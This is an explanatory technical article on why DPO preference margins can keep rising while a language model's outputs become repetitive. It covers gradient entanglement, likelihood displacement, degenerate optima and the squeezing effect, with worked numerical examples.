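# Why preference margins can rise while outputs turn repetitive in off-policy DPO

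## Background: preference training and repetitive text

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many people now run DPO on datasets that others collected.

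DPO practitioners often track the margin, which is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Ren (2025) notes in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that this margin can keep rising throughout training on a fixed dataset while the model's own outputs become more repetitive. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute this to the "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an unlikely answer moves probability onto whatever output was already most likely.

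Loops are one example of a wider problem, in which the training curve improves while the model's outputs get worse. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for agents that use software tools, and warns that training can produce a high margin while suppressing behaviour that used to be correct. One configuration reduced the score on banking tasks to 0.01.

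### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

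All the tokens share that denominator, and much of the later argument depends on this. If A's logit rises from 2 to 3 and the other two logits stay the same, A's probability rises to 0.844, while B's falls to 0.114 and C's to 0.042. B and C each lose more than half their probability. The same arithmetic applies to every token in a real vocabulary, which usually has more than 50,000.

A response is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

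$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $L$ is its length in tokens, $y_l$ is its $l$-th token, $y_{<l}$ is the tokens before that one, and $\pi$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is −2.41. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more likely text. A response of fifty tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a log-probability of about −115. A change of 10 in log-probability multiplies or divides the response's probability by about 22,000.

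The term $y_{<l}$ refers to the earlier tokens of the response being scored, whether or not the model would have generated them. Using these tokens as context is called teacher forcing. For example, if the response in the dataset is "Turn off the gas", the model receives "Turn off the" as context when scoring "gas", even if it would have begun its own response with "Call a plumber". A causal mask inside the network hides the later tokens at each position, so the software can score the entire response in one pass.

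During generation, the model conditions each token on the ones it has already produced instead of on a dataset response, so an early oddity can lead to more of the same. Training logs report log-probabilities for responses that the model did not write, which makes them a poor guide to what it will generate on its own.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A model fresh from pre-training continues text; it does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. The trainer collects prompts with good responses and minimises the negative log-probability of those responses under teacher forcing:

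$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_l^+ \mid x, y_{<l}^+)$$

Lowering the SFT loss means raising the probability of the response $y^+$. Other responses can lose probability as a result, since the total must stay at one, but the loss has no term that lowers a particular response. Ren and Sutherland describe SFT as teaching a model "what to do" and preference training as also teaching it "what not to do".

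In the pipelines relevant here, DPO starts from the SFT model and measures change against a frozen copy of it.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a perfect one, so Rafailov and colleagues, like others before them, use preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The rejected response may be reasonable, only weaker than the preferred one.

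The older way to use such pairs has two stages. The trainer first fits a reward model, a network that outputs a score $r(x, y)$ for any response, so that preferred responses score higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where the expectation runs over responses that the model itself writes. The second term is a penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of the trained model $\pi_\theta$ has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps outputs diverse, so that the model does not collapse onto a single high-scoring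 answer. Repetitive output was thus a known hazard of preference training before DPO existed.

DPO gets rid of the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that it sums to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

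$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. It takes the probability that an annotator prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ to be $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid, a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the *difference* of two rewards appears. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in each and cancels. With the trained model in place of $\pi^*$, maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

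$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols are:

- $\mathcal{D}$, the dataset of preference pairs, with $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it;
- $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$;
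- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, usually the SFT model, which stays fixed;
- $\beta$, a positive constant that carries over from the KL penalty;
- $\sigma$, the sigmoid.

The quantity inside the sigmoid is the reward margin. It equals the trained model's margin minus the reference model's margin, all multiplied by $\beta$. Training software computes every log-probability in it under teacher forcing.

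At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the reward margin is 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training widens the gap between the two log-probabilities by 20, the reward margin rises to 2, the sigmoid gives 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.127.

The gradient shows how an update gets there. For one pair, with $m$ for the reward margin, it is

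$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\Big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so the first term in the square brackets pushes the preferred response up and the second pushes the rejected response down. The downward push is the negative gradient, which SFT lacks. The factor in front scales both pushes. In the example, it falls from 0.05 to about 0.012 as the reward margin grows to 2, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute less. Rafailov and colleagues thought this weighting was important because a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate.

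*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL penalty as entering DPO implicitly, through the reference model. This is correct as an account of how the loss is derived. In the loss itself, however, the reference model appears only in the scores of the two labelled responses, so the loss does not measure divergence over the text that the model would generate itself.

A model can reach a low DPO loss and still perform worse than plain SFT, even when its outputs don't loop. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) trained three small models on medical exam questions, using randomly chosen wrong options as the rejected responses. For two of them, the DPO loss fell to 0.066 and 0.030 before rising to a plateau, and accuracy ended 8 and 14 points below that of plain SFT. On a single pair, a loss of 0.030 corresponds to a reward margin of about 3.5, so the model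 was separating the pairs very confidently. The third and weakest model was more accurate with DPO (0.640) than with plain SFT (0.570).

### Off-policy and on-policy data

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever produces the behaviour, here the language model. Data is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it and off-policy if a person or another model wrote it.

Ren and Sutherland's experiments use Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of paired assistant replies. The data is off-policy because the model being trained did not generate the replies. In one dialogue, a user wants to get the smell of cigarettes out of a room. The preferred reply asks what happened, and the rejected reply offers more help if the user describes the situation.

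An on-policy version would draw two replies to the same prompt from the model being trained and have a judge mark the better one. After the update, the trainer would draw new replies from the updated model. This requires a judge to be available throughout the run.

The recipe of Rafailov and colleagues falls between these. They sample both responses from the reference model and collect human labels. Those pairs are on-policy at the first step, when the trained model and the reference model are identical, and become increasingly off-policy as training moves the trained model away from the reference. They note that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets. If the model that generated the data is unavailable, they advise running SFT on the preferred responses first, to bring the reference model closer to the data.

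A response is off-policy if it came from a source other than the model being trained. The model may still give it high probability, but usually doesn't. Ren and Sutherland expect both responses in an off-policy pair to come from regions to which the model gives little probability, while responses sampled from the model tend to have high probability under it.

### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

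A trained model produces a probability distribution over next tokens, and a decoding rule picks one token from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. With the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 from the earlier example, it picks A every time. Beam search is more thorough because it keeps several candidate continuations at each step and looks for one with high total probability.

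Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so A comes up about two times in three and C about one time in eleven. Temperature adjusts how adventurous the draw is. Before the softmax, the software divides every logit by a number $T$:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.5$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| $T = 1$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| $T = 2$ | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

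As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Training can have the same effect as lowering $T$, even if the decoding settings stay the same. For example, if an update doubled the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, sampling at $T = 1$ would give exactly the probabilities in the top row of the table.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which cuts off the unlikely tail instead. The method keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold and samples from that set. In the example, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps A and B, rescales their probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269, and never produces C.

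Holtzman and colleagues use "degeneration" for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop, and they documented it in GPT-2, which predates DPO by years. Ren's thesis illustrates looping with "The capital of China is the capital of China is the capital ..." and also includes real outputs from models after DPO. One repeats the phrase "and thank you for using me!" many times, mostly alternating with a request to ask the model for more help in the future.

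Degenerate responses were the exception in these experiments. When Ren and Sutherland compared fine-tuned versions of a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 test questions, they excluded such responses, and only slightly fewer than 1,000 remained.

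## What a rising margin shows and what it leaves open

The reference model's part of the reward margin is constant. Ren writes the rest as $\beta$ times a difference, the SFT loss on the rejected response minus the SFT loss on the preferred response. The DPO loss can therefore fall while the SFT loss on the preferred responses rises, as long as the SFT loss on the rejected responses rises more.

Suppose the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −140, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Here are two places where training could end:

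| | Preferred | Rejected | Difference | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −140 | −140 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Run A | −100 | −140 | 40 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Run B | −150 | −190 | 40 | 4 | 0.018 |

In run A, the preferred response became about $2 \times 10^{17}$ times more likely and the rejected response stayed where it was. In run B, the preferred response became 22,000 times less likely. Both runs have the same loss, although most people would call run A a success and worry about run B. The weight on the next update is also the same, $\beta(1-\sigma(4))$, or about 0.0018. Nothing in the loss pulls run B back towards run A, because adding the same number to both log-probabilities leaves the reward margin unchanged.

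### What one update does to the pair

Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Each is a vector with one entry per model parameter, and it points in the direction that raises that response's log-probability fastest. One step of gradient descent on a single pair, with learning rate $\eta$ and reward margin $m$, changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g^+ - g^-), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

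For a small step, the change in any log-probability is roughly the dot product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$. (The dot product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way.) This gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx C\,\big(|g^+|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx C\,\big(g^+\!\cdot g^- - |g^-|^2\big)$$

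Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin:

$$\Delta\,\text{margin} \approx C\,|g^+ - g^-|^2$$

The right-hand side is a positive constant times a squared length, so it is never negative. To first order, an update on a pair therefore cannot shrink that pair's margin, regardless of how the probability of each response changes.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive these formulas and call the coupling "gradient entanglement". The change in each response depends on the other's gradient through the dot product $g^+\!\cdot g^-$. Some small numbers show the effect, with $C$ set to 1:

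| $\lvert g^+\rvert^2$ | $\lvert g^-\rvert^2$ | $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 | +11 |

Suppose the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected responses have squared lengths of 4 and 9, and their dot product is 5. The update then makes both responses less likely. If the lengths are swapped, both become more likely, and the margin grows by 3 in either case. The update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, only when the dot product is smaller than both squared lengths. The preferred response cannot become less likely while the rejected one becomes more likely, because the margin would then shrink.

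When the dot product lies between the two squared lengths, both log-probabilities move in the same direction, which depends on which gradient is longer. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response often has the longer gradient, which makes both responses less likely. This may be because of the softmax, since the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is close to zero when the token is nearly certain and has a length of at least about 1 when the token is very unlikely. Unlikely responses therefore tend to have longer gradients, although the rest of the network can change this. As DPO makes the rejected response less likely, that response's gradient will tend to lengthen further.

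The dot product tends to be large when the two responses resemble each other. If both begin with "I think", those two tokens have the same log-probabilities in each response and cancel out of the margin. But their gradient remains in both $g^+$ and $g^-$, and adds its squared length to the dot product. Yuan and colleagues show in simplified settings that the dot product grows as the responses share more similar tokens. They also find that it can be large and positive for whole responses while small or negative at individual tokens, so the coupling can be strong even where the two answers disagree on the words that matter.

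The guarantee that the margin rises covers only a small step on one pair. For a different pair with gradients $h^+$ and $h^-$, the same update changes that pair's margin by $C\,(g^+ - g^-)\cdot(h^+ - h^-)$, which can be positive or negative. Real training also averages over batches and usually rescales the gradient before applying it. A rise in the margin over a whole run, or on held-out pairs, is therefore an empirical finding about that run, though not a surprising one.

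### Both directions in practice

Yuan and colleagues trained two models on preference pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and tracked log-probabilities on held-out pairs for about 5,000 steps. The margin grew in both models. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both trended down in Llama-3 8B, while both trended up in Mistral 7B, especially towards the end. The two log-probabilities also moved together from step to step, as we would expect from the formulas when the dot product is large.

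The Mistral result needs some caution, because the paper's later discussion describes DPO as lowering both log-probabilities in that model. The evidence is stronger for the case where both fall. Still, the algebra allows either direction. Yuan and colleagues derive a similar coupling for many related losses that also use a difference between the two log-probabilities, sometimes after dividing each by the length of its response.

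Whether it is harmful for the probabilities of both responses to rise or fall together depends on what the pairs are for. If the rejected responses are unsafe, a joint rise is harmful because the model has become more likely to produce what the annotators rejected. A joint fall is the problem if the preferred responses are correct proofs or the work of a stronger model. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability while the loss improves. Yuan and colleagues concede that the right behaviour is less clear when the preferred response is merely the better of two drafts from a model still in training. The model could reasonably give less probability to both drafts if it had found something better, but the margin can't be used to tell whether it has.

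### Accuracy on pairs

Accuracy can mean either the share of pairs with a positive reward margin or the share in which the trained model gives the preferred response more probability than the rejected one.

If the reference model ranks a pair the wrong way round, the reward margin can become positive while the trained model still ranks the rejected response higher. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −150 and the rejected one −140, and training raises the preferred response to −148 while leaving the rejected one unchanged. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the reward margin is 0.2, so the pair counts as correct by the reward measure, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.598. But the model still assigns the rejected response about 3,000 times the probability of the preferred one. The reward margin would have to pass 1 before the ranking flipped.

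Cho makes this point in *Continued musing on DPO* with a hinge loss, a simplified version of DPO that falls to zero as soon as the trained model's margin matches the reference model's. On the pair above, the hinge loss is already zero, so learning stops with the ranking still wrong. The original DPO loss starts at 0.693, with each pair getting half of the maximum weight, so Cho is mistaken in suggesting that it also starts close to zero, which would leave little to learn. Ordinary DPO keeps training on a wrongly ranked pair after the reward margin turns positive and may eventually correct the ranking, but a high reward accuracy doesn't show that it has.

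Suppose training does get every ranking right. This still only compares two responses with each other.

### The probability outside the pair

To see how much room this leaves, take a model that can give one of a handful of short answers, and look at two ways in which it might change:

| Output | Reference | Spread-out model | Peaked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Rejected | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
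| Most likely other answer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| All remaining answers | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.029 |

Both trained models assign the preferred answer 40 times the probability of the rejected one. They have the same reward margin (0.37 at $\beta = 0.1$), the same loss and the same perfect accuracy on the pair. The spread-out model gives the preferred answer 40% of the time. The peaked model gives it less often than the reference model did, and nearly always gives an answer that no annotator saw.

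The KL divergence from the reference model is lower for the peaked model (0.33) than for the spread-out one (0.57), so it would not reveal the problem here either. It is lower because the peaked model mostly adds probability to outputs that were already more likely under the reference model.

In principle, enough comparisons would determine the model's whole distribution over responses. If only four answers were possible, this would take three independent log-probability differences, since probabilities sum to one, and each pair supplies one difference. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a preference dataset directly compares only a few thousand or a few million of them. The probabilities of the rest depend on how the network generalises.

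The labelled responses also have very low probabilities. A log-probability of −140 corresponds to about $10^{-61}$, and even after the improvement in run A, the preferred response has a probability of only about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Such low probabilities are normal for long responses, including most of those that a healthy model generates. But they mean that the margin compares two tiny numbers, while almost all of the probability is on other responses.

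To first order, an unlabelled response with gradient $h$ changes by $C\,(h\cdot g^+ - h\cdot g^-)$. In the case where the preferred response fell by 1 and the rejected one by 4, suppose $C = 1$, $h\cdot g^+ = 1$ and $h\cdot g^- = -2$. The unlabelled response then gains 3. With a different $h$, it could gain or lose 30, and the margin would still grow by 3.

If both labelled responses lose probability, unlabelled responses must gain it, because probabilities sum to one. That constraint doesn't determine which responses gain, or whether the gain is spread over millions of sensible answers or goes to a single bad one.

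### Optima that abandon the data

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a simple setting, training for longer does not remove the ambiguity. The setting assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate adjustable parameter for each response.

If 73 of 100 annotators preferred one response, the Bradley–Terry model would put the reward difference at about 1, and DPO trained on all 100 verdicts would have its lowest loss on that pair at that same reward margin. Most datasets contain only one verdict per pair, which makes the observed share 100%. The sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity, so the loss on the pair keeps falling as the reward margin grows.

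Because no two pairs share a response, the model can push every reward margin towards infinity at once. Fisch and colleagues show that this drives the probability of every rejected response to zero, while the preferred responses only need to keep a probability above zero. A model that gives each preferred response a probability of $10^{-30}$ and nearly all the remaining probability to a sentence absent from the dataset does as well on this loss as a model that always gives a preferred response.

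Raising $\beta$ does not rule out the bad solutions. Fisch and colleagues write that it can slow the approach to a degenerate solution but "cannot alter the final destination". Ren, following Rafailov and colleagues, describes a larger $\beta$ as holding the trained model closer to the reference model once the margin is positive. These descriptions are compatible because, to reach a reward margin of 4, the gap between the log-probabilities has to widen by 40 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only by 8 when it is 0.5, and the updates become very small soon afterwards. A larger $\beta$ can therefore limit how far the model moves in a run of ordinary length, but it does not influence which unlabelled outputs gain probability.

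Fisch and colleagues analyse a setting with a separate parameter for each response, which no language model has. In a real network, raising the probability of one response also raises the probability of similar ones, which could keep the model near sensible text. They argue that their setting is closer to practice than it looks, because models have billions of parameters and datasets usually have one or a few annotations per example. This is a fair defence of the claim that a model can fit all the labels, but it gives weaker support to the claim that nothing links one response to another.

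Their theorem is also about which models are optima of the loss, and these include good models as well as bad ones. It doesn't predict which kind gradient descent will approach, or how close a run of a few epochs will get. It also doesn't identify which unlabelled response will gain probability. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is a more specific claim, since it does identify the output that gains.

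### The rejected response and the argmax sequence

The margin can rise while the rejected response becomes more likely and the model starts to produce it, and the Mistral curves may be an example. That failure would be different from repetition. The rejected reply in a dataset such as Anthropic-HH is usually ordinary writing that an annotator liked less, so a model that drifted towards it would give weaker or less safe answers but would have no particular tendency to loop.

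In the explanation of repetition by Ren and Sutherland, the rejected response usually loses probability, and so does the preferred one. The gain goes to what the model already found most likely. They measure this with the argmax sequence, written $y^*$, which consists of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response under teacher forcing. For the response "Turn off the gas", with invented probabilities, this might look as follows:

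| Text so far | Next token in the preferred response | Model's most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | Turn (0.05) | Call (0.60) |
| Turn | off (0.70) | off (0.70) |
| Turn off | the (0.90) | the (0.90) |
| Turn off the | gas (0.20) | oven (0.50) |

The argmax sequence is "Call off the oven", which is nonsense. Ren stresses that an argmax sequence need not be fluent or grammatical, and that it differs from greedy decoding output. Greedy decoding would have continued from "Call" instead of "Turn".

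Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives 0.189, a log-probability of −1.67. For the preferred response, the product is 0.0063, a log-probability of −5.07. The argmax sequence can never score lower than the preferred response, because it contains the most probable token at each position, given the same context. Its score measures how concentrated the model's predictions are when each one is conditioned on the preceding tokens of the preferred response. It is not the probability that the model would write "Call off the oven".

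The preferred response's log-probability gives only this lower bound on the argmax sequence's log-probability. In run B, the preferred response ended at −150, so the argmax sequence could be anywhere from −150 to just below zero, and the reward margin would be 4 in every case.

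## What one negative update does to a distribution

At each position of a rejected response, DPO pushes down the probability of one token. Ren and Sutherland explain the squeezing effect by isolating one such prediction. They use multiclass logistic regression, in which a single layer of trainable weights turns a fixed feature vector into the logits of a softmax. A language model's last layer has the same form, although training a language model also changes the features. Each possible output is a label, and the target is the label whose probability the update pushes down.

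### How the logits change

The log-probability of the target $y$ is $\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. There are two ways to reduce it: lower the target's own logit, or raise another logit and so enlarge the sum. Gradient descent does both at once. The derivative of $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$, so one negative step changes each logit by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y]\big)$$

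where $\mathbb{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other label. The positive number $\eta$ is the effective step size, which is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. In DPO, the factor $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$ multiplies it as well.

The target's logit therefore falls by $\eta(1-p_y)$, and every other logit rises in proportion to that label's current probability. Ren illustrates this with a target whose logit is −10 and a rival whose logit is 10. The rival has nearly all the probability, so its logit rises by almost as much as the target's falls.

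Squeezing requires these rises in the other logits. If only the target's logit fell, one term in the softmax denominator would shrink and every other label's probability would rise by the same factor. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive squeezing by lowering the target's logit alone and concludes that almost all other labels lose probability, but its own formula implies that they all gain.

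### The two guarantees

For any change in the logits, the ratio of a label's new probability to its old one is

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_i} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\Delta z_j - \Delta z_i}}$$

The denominator is an average of exponentials, weighted by the old probabilities. Label $i$ gains probability if this average is below 1 and loses probability if it is above 1. Ren and Sutherland use an equivalent formula to prove two results.

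**The target loses probability** because its average is above 1. In that average, the exponent is zero for the target itself and $\eta(1 + p_j - p_y)$, which is positive, for any other label $j$.

**The most likely untargeted label, $i^*$, rises.** For any untargeted label $j$, the exponent is $\eta(p_j - p_{i^*})$, which cannot be positive because no untargeted label is more likely than $i^*$. For the target, the exponent is $\eta(p_y - p_{i^*} - 1)$, which is negative. The average of the exponentials is therefore below 1, so the probability of $i^*$ increases.

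Both results hold for every starting distribution and every step size. If the target is the most likely label, $i^*$ is the second most likely. In their summary, Ren and Sutherland also say the lost probability goes "largely" to $i^*$, but their proof does not establish this. For example, with 50 equally likely labels, each of the 49 others receives only 1/49 of the probability the target loses.

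*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, analyses the same logit update and proves a third result, which concerns the labels other than the target. When their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the update never increases the entropy of the resulting distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. The entropy stays the same if these labels all started with equal probability.

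### A distribution with five labels

Suppose five labels, A to E, have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, and $\eta$ is 1. The table shows the distribution after a single negative update on E, B or A. These are worked examples of the update rule, not results reported in any paper.

| Label | Before | Push on E | Push on B | Push on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.805 | 0.879 | 0.598 |
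| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.282 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.061 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.048 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Pushing down E produces the squeezing effect. E's probability starts at only 0.01 and falls by about 0.008, yet A's rises by 0.105. The rest of A's gain comes from B, C and D, which the update did not target. Here, "bystanders" are labels like these that are neither the target nor the most likely other label.

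Pushing down A, by contrast, raises the probability of all four other labels and flattens the overall distribution. But B's share of the probability outside A still grows from 0.667 to 0.701, as follows from the entropy result.

### Which labels gain

For a small step, the change in a label's probability is approximately $p_i$ times the difference between its own logit change and the average logit change, weighted by probability. That average is $\eta(S - p_y)$, where $S = \sum_j p_j^2$. An untargeted label therefore changes by

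$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, p_i\,\big(p_i + p_y - S\big)$$

To first order, an untargeted label gains probability only if $p_i$ is greater than $S - p_y$. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026), which studies how a student model learns from a teacher's scores on the student's own text, derives the same threshold and calls it the "watershed".

$S$ is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution produce the same label. It equals $1/V$ when $V$ labels are equally likely, and approaches 1 as one label becomes certain. In the five-label example, $S$ is 0.534:

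- With E as the target, a label needs more than 0.524 to gain, so only A does.
- With B as the target, the threshold drops to 0.334, which still leaves only A above it.
- With A as the target, the threshold is −0.166, so every other label gains.

The result in the last case holds whenever the target is the most likely label. $S$ cannot exceed the largest probability, so the threshold is then at or below zero, and a small step raises the probability of every other label.

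The test comes from a small-step approximation, but its prediction that a label will fall holds for every step size. With the starting distribution fixed, each label's log-probability is a concave function of $\eta$, so a label that falls at first keeps falling as $\eta$ grows. A label that gains from a small step may still lose from a large one, unless it is $i^*$.

### Peaked and flat distributions

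Ren and Sutherland report that squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked. In their extreme case, one untargeted label has most of the probability, and the probabilities of all the others fall. The first-order test explains this, because concentrating the probability raises $S$, which raises the threshold the other labels must exceed to gain probability.

The test also gives "very peaked" a usable meaning. If $i^*$ has probability $q$, then $S$ is greater than $q^2$, while the target and any one bystander together have at most $1-q$. Every bystander must fall once $q^2$ reaches $1-q$, at $q \approx 0.618$. This condition is sufficient for any step size and any target other than the leading label, though bystanders can all fall at lower values of $q$. Language models often meet it, giving one token more than 62% of the probability at a position.

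*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a small experiment that fits this picture. To imitate SFT, Luo, Deng and colleagues trained a three-class model for 10 epochs with class 0 as the correct answer. They then applied negative steps to class 1. Only class 0 gained probability. Class 2 lost probability along with class 1, although the negative steps targeted only class 1.

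At the other extreme, if all labels start out equally likely, the other labels gain equal shares of the probability the target loses. Ren and Sutherland prove this for any step size.

Their claim about the middle case, a "slightly non-uniform" distribution, is weaker. They expect less likely labels to tend to fall and more likely ones to tend to rise, but say this may not be guaranteed. This pattern often fails. For example, if five labels have probabilities 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16, pushing down the middle one with $\eta = 1$ raises all four others, including the least likely, which rises from 0.16 to 0.175. Here $S$ is 0.204 and the threshold is only 0.004.

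For any distribution, the update multiplies the ratio of one untargeted label's probability to another's by $e^{\eta(p_i - p_j)}$, so the more likely label always gains relative to the less likely one. In the flat example, the label at 0.24 grows by about 19% and the one at 0.16 by about 9%. An untargeted label loses probability in absolute terms only when its probability is below $S - p_y$.

Several high-probability labels can also gain together. With probabilities 0.40, 0.38, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.01, a negative update on the last label raises the first two to 0.429 and 0.400. The summary at the end of the appendix's toy experiments is that each token's probability mass is squeezed to the label with the highest confidence. This describes the effect well once one label dominates, but it is too strong before then.

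### Does an unlikely target make the effect worse?

Off-policy rejected responses often contain unlikely tokens, so the argument depends heavily on what happens when a negative update targets an unlikely label. Ren and Sutherland say that when the target is less likely, the other labels fall more and the most likely label rises more. The first claim is right, but the second is wrong if we compare two targets in the same distribution with the same step size.

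In the five-label example, A rises to 0.879 when the target is B, with probability 0.20, but only to 0.805 when the target is E, with probability 0.01. This is not an accident of the numbers. The exact new probability of any untargeted label is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{\eta p_i}}{T - p_y\, e^{\eta p_y}\,(1 - e^{-\eta})}, \qquad T = \sum_j p_j\, e^{\eta p_j}$$

$T$ is the same whichever label the update targets, but the amount subtracted from it grows with $p_y$. Targeting a less likely label therefore leaves a larger denominator, and every label targeted in neither case ends up lower, including the top one. Consistent with the first half of the trend, C and D end lower after the push on E than after the push on B, but A does too.

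About 80% of the probability A gains comes from B when B is the target, but less than 8% comes from E when E is the target. The bystanders supply the rest, so they lose 0.097 in total when E is the target, compared with 0.035 when B is. Part of that gap arises because B counts as a bystander only when E is the target, but C and D also lose more in that case. An unlikely target is harmful because it has too little probability to supply A's gain, so most of the gain comes from labels that the annotators did not reject.

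The appendix is worded more carefully than the summary in the main text. The heading of its fourth claim states only that a smaller $p_y$ makes the labels below the top "easier to decay". The supporting argument, that an unlikely target contributes less to raising the other labels, applies to the top label too. Ren nevertheless repeats the main text's stronger version in the thesis.

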